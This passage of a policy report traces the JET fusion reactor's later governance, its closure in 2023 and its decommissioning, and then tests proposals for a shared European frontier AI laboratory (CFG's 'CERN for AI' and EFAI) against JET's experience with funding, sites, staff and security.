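The joint undertaking was due to end in 1990. Ministers extended it in 1988 to the end of 1992, in 1991 to the end of 1996, and in 1996 to the end of 1999. It then expired and the UKAEA took over the machine, as the statutes required.

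From 2000 the UKAEA operated JET under a contract with the European Commission. The national laboratories planned the experiments together under the European Fusion Development Agreement (EFDA), signed with the Commission, and sent their own scientists to Culham to run them. EUROfusion, a consortium of the laboratories, replaced EFDA in 2014. That July the Commission signed a €283 million contract for five more years of operation.

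Britain now owned the machine and employed the people who ran it, while Euratom paid most of the cost and European scientists decided how to use it. This simpler arrangement lasted 24 years, slightly longer than the joint undertaking. Running a finished machine probably needed less shared governance than building one, because the partners no longer had to agree on a site, a design or large construction contracts. But they also lost the safeguard in the 1978 statutes that barred the host from ever withdrawing. The new contracts had end dates and did not stop Britain from leaving Euratom.

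On 29 March 2017 the British government gave notice that it would leave Euratom as well as the European Union. The UKAEA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2016-17* (2017) linked JET to well over half of the organisation's turnover. The 2014 contract was running out, and in March 2019 Britain and the Commission agreed to extend it whether or not Britain stayed in Euratom. Britain left in January 2020, but scientists from 28 European countries kept using JET, which set its last two energy records after that date.

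### Why JET closed in 2023

JET ran past several planned closing dates. In the mid-2010s the UKAEA expected it to close in 2018, but the Commission was already considering an extension. According to the UKAEA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2020/21*, "the EU fusion community" decided that year on the final closing date, the end of 2023. The chief executive attributed the decision to JET's ageing infrastructure and ITER's planned start in 2025.

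The second reason had largely disappeared by 2023. ITER was years behind schedule, and its D-T experiments are now due to begin only in 2039. When officials confirmed JET's closure in October 2023, the group Scientists for JET started a petition for a review. Its members feared a long gap with no comparable machine and the loss of experienced people. More than 750 people signed, according to The Stack's *Supercomputer cluster planned for site of shut-down European fusion reactor*.

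JET's age was a problem, but the machine had set a record that same month and could still do useful work. The decision whether to keep repairing it depended on money. In the presentation *JET Decommissioning*, Thorne (2023), a UKAEA programme manager, accepted that scientists could learn more from JET but called this "extremely expensive" and added, "No funding is available from any source to continue this work." She also argued that JET had met its aims and that taking it apart would teach engineers how to dismantle fusion power stations. The argument about teaching engineers was convenient for the UKAEA, which was in charge of the dismantling, and it supports dismantling JET carefully at some point more than it supports doing so in 2023.

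JET most likely closed because neither Britain nor Euratom would pay for an old machine, and Brexit made each of them less willing. The laboratories had chosen the closing date more than two years before the government announced, on 7 September 2023, that it would pursue a national fusion strategy instead of joining the Euratom research programme as an associate. But Euratom had paid for most of JET's earlier extensions, and the announcement removed the most obvious way for it to fund another. ITER's delay had strengthened the scientific case for keeping JET just as Euratom, its main funder, lost much of its reason to spend money in Britain.

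JET's last pulse, in December 2023, was its 105,842nd.

### Dismantling the machine

The British government is paying for the dismantling through its energy department. The other countries that used JET for forty years are not contributing. In 2021 the UKAEA took over responsibility for the work from the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which deals with Britain's old fission sites. *JET’s repurposing and decommissioning programme*, from the UKAEA, gives an end date of about 2040.

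Nobody has a reliable total cost for decommissioning JET. The UKAEA put the liability at £256.5 million before discounting in its 2014/15 accounts, as reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority*. That is probably too low now because prices have risen and two more D-T campaigns have left tritium in the new wall. In 2023 the UKAEA was seeking approval for an outline plan, a stage at which the government accepts 20 per cent uncertainty. Thorne explained that a cost review had found the uncertainty for the whole programme too high, so the managers divided it into stages and seek funding for one at a time.

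Components come out of JET as intermediate-level radioactive waste. If heating them in a furnace removes enough tritium, they become low-level waste, which costs up to ten times less to dispose of, according to World Nuclear News' *Detritiation facility reopens at Culham* (2026). The furnace returned to service in August 2026 after a year of upgrades. In *Refreshed priorities for JET Decommissioning and Repurposing (JDR)*, the programme's director, Zac Scott, reports that operators removed 66 sample tiles and components in the first two years. About 3,000 remain.

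Budget limits are already slowing the work. After the government's 2025 spending review, managers prepared a cheaper version of the second stage, which the UKAEA's board considered in January (*Board Meeting*, 2026). The second stage began in April, and Scott acknowledges deferring some projects to fit the budget. In its July business plan, the UKAEA (2026) promised to continue "to a timetable subject to affordability". An article in Nuclear Engineering International warns that delaying waste processing can raise the total cost and recommends a dedicated fund. JET's partners could have paid into such a fund while the machine was running.

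### Data centres on the JET site

JET left Culham with an unusually strong electricity supply. In 2024 the UKAEA invited interest in using it for data centres and offered 575 MW at peak and 144 MW continuously. The continuous figure matters more for computing, because a data centre runs all day, whereas JET drew its power in short bursts. In January 2025 the British government named Culham its first "AI Growth Zone", an area where it wants to speed up the building of data centres. The UKAEA then issued a tender notice offering about ten acres and an initial 100 MW for a data centre there.

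The project so far is much smaller. In March 2026 the government announced £45 million for Sunrise, a 1.4 MW supercomputer for fusion research. The UKAEA's *£45 million for UK's first AI supercomputer to accelerate fusion energy* gave a target start date of June 2026, but Culham Campus' *£45 million 'Sunrise' AI supercomputer to power new AI Growth Zone* (2026) moved this back to October. In September the UKAEA and Princeton's fusion laboratory signed a declaration to explore linking Sunrise to an American system and training AI models on data from both laboratories' current tokamaks, according to the UKAEA's *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic* (2026).

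JET's forty years of data could be useful for the same purpose, but much of the UKAEA's data is still raw, unchecked or closed to commercial users. The UKAEA reported that one expert interviewed for a Google DeepMind essay called it a "stranded asset".

The large data centre remains a plan. Contractors are clearing JET's old power equipment to make room for a fourth transformer connecting the site to the national grid, according to the UKAEA's *JDR trials asset-based decommissioning with Ramco (UK)*. The UKAEA has been looking for a private investor to develop the campus. On 30 November 2026, Oxford Clarion's *Oxfordshire welcomes its new AI overlords* still listed the Culham zone among the county's proposed data centres.

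## Proposals for a shared AI facility, tested against JET

The closest AI counterparts to JET are two European plans for a laboratory shared by several governments. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, designed a "CERN for AI" in 2025, but nobody has built it. The new European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) has not yet started work.

Neither project seems to have used JET as a model. CFG looked to CERN and ARPA, the American defence research agency, which gives its programme managers money and wide freedom to pursue ambitious ideas. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) came closer to JET by suggesting an international AI safety project modelled on CERN and ITER, JET's successor. CFG did recommend JET's legal form, the joint undertaking, which the EU can now also create outside the nuclear field.

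### The "CERN for AI" plan

CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, published in late January 2025, estimates that the laboratory would need €30–35 billion over its first three years. Most of this would come from the EU, the member countries and large private partners. The laboratory could also license its technology and rent out computing capacity.

Researchers would work together at one "talent hub", and one to five "compute hubs" would house the computers. Programme directors would pay outside groups to do open research, and in-house teams would do the work that needed secrecy or close collaboration. The research would focus mainly on making AI systems reliable and understandable. CFG wanted the laboratory to be capable of matching the leading companies one day, but did not expect it to do so from the start.

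A board of member countries would have the final say, with advice from two boards of independent experts. The first members would be EU and EEA countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Tiered membership would let other countries join later without giving them the most sensitive technology.

CFG argued that the EU could not get the same result by expanding its "AI factories", which give start-ups and academics time on supercomputers. One factory could spend at most €400 million on computing, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's best chips at the time. OpenAI and other companies were building clusters of more than 100,000.

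### From the Franco-German plan to EFAI

In November 2025 France, Germany and the European Commission announced a European Frontier AI Initiative. They wanted it to be the best-funded non-profit frontier AI project in the world and planned to launch it in the first quarter of 2026. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* welcomed the plan, but warned that the founders still had to agree on a precise mission, on security and on a way to make decisions without requiring consensus.

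EFAI is almost certainly the earlier initiative under a new name. France, Germany and the Commission are behind both, and each is a non-profit laboratory with public and private backing. Their research plans also overlap. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists "world models", which predict how physical surroundings change, among the earlier initiative's priorities, and Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) gives them as an example of EFAI's planned research. If the two are the same, the launch on 2 December came at least eight months late. By then Finland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland had joined, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026).

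The governments are to supply time on public supercomputers, and private backers most of the cash. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports private pledges of €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year. CFG's plan would have cost more than sixty times as much each year, although its budget also had to cover the computers. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion for EFAI, with work expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. The governments have not yet decided what each will contribute, according to *IA*, from the Luxembourg news site Paperjam.

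### What 100 million GPU-hours can do

Le Fil IA also reports that EFAI will have 100 million GPU-hours a year. A GPU-hour is one AI processor running for one hour. The site's AI agents write its articles and publish them without a human reading them first, so the figure may be unreliable.

A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU-hours is the work of about 11,400 processors running all year. Suppose that each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, and that it reaches 40 per cent of that speed in practice because processors spend much of their time waiting for data. The total is then:

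100 million × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations

On paper, EFAI could carry out one training run of 10²⁶ operations each year. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models his company released that year took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

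In practice, EFAI would have much less computing power for a single model, because researchers also need it for experiments. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If EFAI used four-fifths of its hours for experiments, about 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations would remain for the final training run. The total would be lower still on some European supercomputers, whose older chips run at about a third of the assumed speed. The hours must also come in large blocks. Jupiter in Germany, Europe's largest AI supercomputer, has about 24,000 processors, and EFAI would need all of them for nearly six months to use its yearly allowance there.

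Kaplan also wrote that recent progress had come more from better algorithms than from extra computing power. This could help EFAI, because a laboratory with good ideas can achieve a lot with modest computing power. But the companies' best methods are largely secret, so EFAI could use as many operations as Anthropic and still train a weaker model.

### One machine or many computers

JET's partners had to pay for a complete tokamak because part of one would have been useless. Computing power is easier to divide. A country can buy a few thousand processors and get useful work from them, and several countries can share a computer without sharing a laboratory.

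EuroHPC, an EU joint undertaking, already buys supercomputers together with the countries that host them and gives researchers and companies across Europe time on them. *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Canada has obtained access to Jupiter and the other EU-funded machines for its researchers and start-ups. In February 2026, EuroHPC and the Commission announced a competition to fund one project to train a frontier model (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Governments that mainly want computing time can therefore get it without a new institution like JET.

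The comparison with JET works better for a single large training run, in which thousands of processors have to exchange data constantly. Google has trained a model across several data centres, but it owned all of them and the network between them. EFAI's members would link national supercomputers with different owners and, in some cases, different kinds of chip.

The EU's planned "AI gigafactories" are closer to JET in scale. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that each should have at least 100,000 advanced chips, which would make it about four times as powerful as the EU's existing AI data centres. In a year, 100,000 chips could supply 876 million GPU-hours, nearly nine times EFAI's reported allowance.

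Computers also age much faster than tokamaks. JET was still setting records after forty years, whereas a leading AI laboratory may want to replace its processors within five. The partners would have to fund a new machine roughly every time EFAI's five-year pledges ran out, and any of them could then leave or ask for a different site. But they would avoid the worst of JET's closing costs, since old processors are not radioactive and the host can sell or reuse them.

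### Choosing the sites

Computers can be spread across several places, so governments can settle a dispute over sites by building at more than one. JET's partners could not do this. The gigafactory programme allows up to seven sites, and companies have to bid for them. *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d’euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin* (Loupia, 2026) reports that 18 member states are behind the call, so some will probably still be disappointed. *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) reports that Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing plans for the largest hubs.

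Seven medium-sized computing centres cannot easily do the work of one very large one. Centres are also best placed where electricity is cheap and plentiful, and McNeil, citing a Commission report, notes that power in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China. Electricity was also the Commission's main argument for Ispra in 1976, but it did not persuade the governments that wanted to host JET themselves.

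Countries could disagree more over where to put CFG's talent hub than over where to put the computers, because there would be only one hub and its host would gain the researchers, the start-ups they founded and much of the prestige. Britain won the right to host JET partly by arguing that its builders needed experienced physicists nearby, and several European cities could make the same argument about AI researchers.

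Majority voting would help only up to a point. EU ministers can use a qualified majority to create the kind of joint undertaking CFG recommends, but they have to agree unanimously on the EU's seven-year budget. A government that lost the vote on a site could hold up the money when the next budget was due, much as one could have done with JET. Paperjam's *Buck et Tluszcz réclament plus d'ambition européenne dans l'IA* reports that a coalition of scientists, entrepreneurs and investors wants leaders to reserve large sums for AI in the 2028–2034 budget.

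EFAI has an advantage over JET because it began with seven willing countries and did not need all 27 to agree. But JET's ministers had settled how to divide the cost before they chose the site, whereas EFAI's governments have left their contributions until after the launch. Each government can now withhold its contribution until it knows what it will get.

### Public and private money

JET ran on public money, and its statutes required members to meet their existing commitments even if they left. A private pledge is enforceable only as far as its contract allows, and a company or investor can lose interest or run short of money within five years. If EFAI's backers can withdraw freely, the laboratory will have more trouble planning than JET did.

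Private money does have advantages. It can arrive without a decision by every finance ministry, and it suits a field in which companies already own much of the equipment and employ many of the best people. Some backers may also offer models, data or computing time. Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind are among those that have pledged such resources to scientists through the Commission's RAISE scheme, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026).

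The difficulty is that an AI investor may hope for a commercial product next year, whereas JET's members could wait decades for one. The founders of the Frontier AI Initiative intended to hand promising projects to private companies once "private capital can take over", as CFG quotes them. Under this plan, taxpayers would carry the early risk, and the companies could take most of the profit unless the governments negotiated a share.

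Promised public money can be uncertain too. For the gigafactories, McNeil reports €10 billion of public money and a hoped-for €20 billion from investors. Loupia puts the EU's share at €5 billion, so the member states would presumably provide the other half of the public money. But Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, writes that only about €1 billion is committed.

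### The director and the staff

JET's strong director and majority voting would carry over to an AI laboratory more easily than its other arrangements. CFG reached similar conclusions without relying on JET. It wants researchers to have wide freedom and the laboratory to run as efficiently as a start-up, and it advises EFAI's founders to avoid deciding by consensus. EFAI has an advisory committee, but this cannot replace a board with clear voting rules. The committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

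But a strong director is riskier in AI. JET's director ran one machine with an agreed purpose, and a bad decision would mostly have wasted time and money. The head of a frontier AI laboratory might have to decide whether to release a model that could help people carry out cyberattacks. This is a good reason for CFG's separate board on scaling and deployment, even if it slows some decisions.

Pay would be harder to settle than at JET, where the dispute was between two groups of public employees. An AI laboratory would have to compete with companies that pay their best researchers far more than any public scale allows. CFG asks how its laboratory could avoid the hiring restrictions that have "plagued other European institutions", but it prefers a joint undertaking, which would make this harder because joint undertakings normally employ staff on EU terms. A non-profit company like the one EFAI's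 founders envisage could probably set its own salaries.

EFAI could still repeat JET's mistake of paying people on the same project very different amounts if its researchers work for the new laboratory while the engineers who keep its computers running remain employees of national centres. JET eventually solved this by having every member lend its staff, but that would not suit EFAI well because a researcher on loan from a university would keep a university salary.

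### Shared results and security

JET's members could use its results for free. EFAI is to be an open laboratory, so it could adopt a similar rule, at least for early research on new kinds of model. Open results would help universities and small companies across Europe and give the smaller member countries a reason to stay even if they hosted nothing.

The rule becomes dangerous if the research succeeds. Nobody could have used JET's data to build a power station in a few weeks, but anyone who copies the weights of a trained model (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can run it almost at once. Publishing the weights also gives them to rival companies and hostile governments. CFG proposes to do sensitive work in-house, protect the weights and give the outer tiers of members less access. This would protect the technology, but some governments would then be paying for results they could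 not see, which was not the case for any member of JET.

Ho and colleagues warned that their joint safety project would need access to the companies' most advanced models, which the companies might refuse for fear that someone would copy them. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where the most powerful systems are built. CFG's laboratory would partly avoid the access problem by training its own models. It would still risk drawing researchers away, and better salaries and computers would attract more of them.

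### A slow field and a fast one

JET's first plasma came 13 years after Pease suggested a large European experiment. Its rivals were public laboratories in other countries, which published their results and were moving at about the same speed. A European AI laboratory would compete with companies that release new models every few months. CFG estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. At that rate, a delay as long as the 22-month dispute over JET's site would raise the cost about tenfold, and the delay to EFAI's launch has already more than doubled it. Kaplan's figures suggest that computing costs have risen more slowly than this for at least one leading company, Anthropic, but EFAI cannot buy Anthropic's methods and so cannot count on the same slower growth.

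Some researchers doubt that Europe should try to catch up in general-purpose AI. Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026), in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, see Europe's best chances in specific applications. They thought a German government deal with Nvidia was sensible but no substitute for European hardware and software. Stan points out that the gigafactories will also use American chips. JET's partners, by contrast, designed their own machine and did not depend on an American company for its most important part.

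CFG had answered this kind of pessimism in 2025, when OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $100 billion on American data centres. It pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had trained strong models with relatively little money, and argued that new methods gave newcomers a chance to compete. It also argued that a non-profit laboratory could pursue risky research that companies neglect, because it would not face the pressure to "release or perish".

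DeepSeek shows that a laboratory does not need the largest budget, but it is a company with one owner and did not have to wait for seven governments to agree. The argument about neglected research is better, and it fits EFAI's interest in new kinds of model. It also makes EFAI more like JET, which governments built because no company would pay for fusion research on that scale. The parallel will weaken if EFAI succeeds, because companies could then copy its published methods and hire its researchers.
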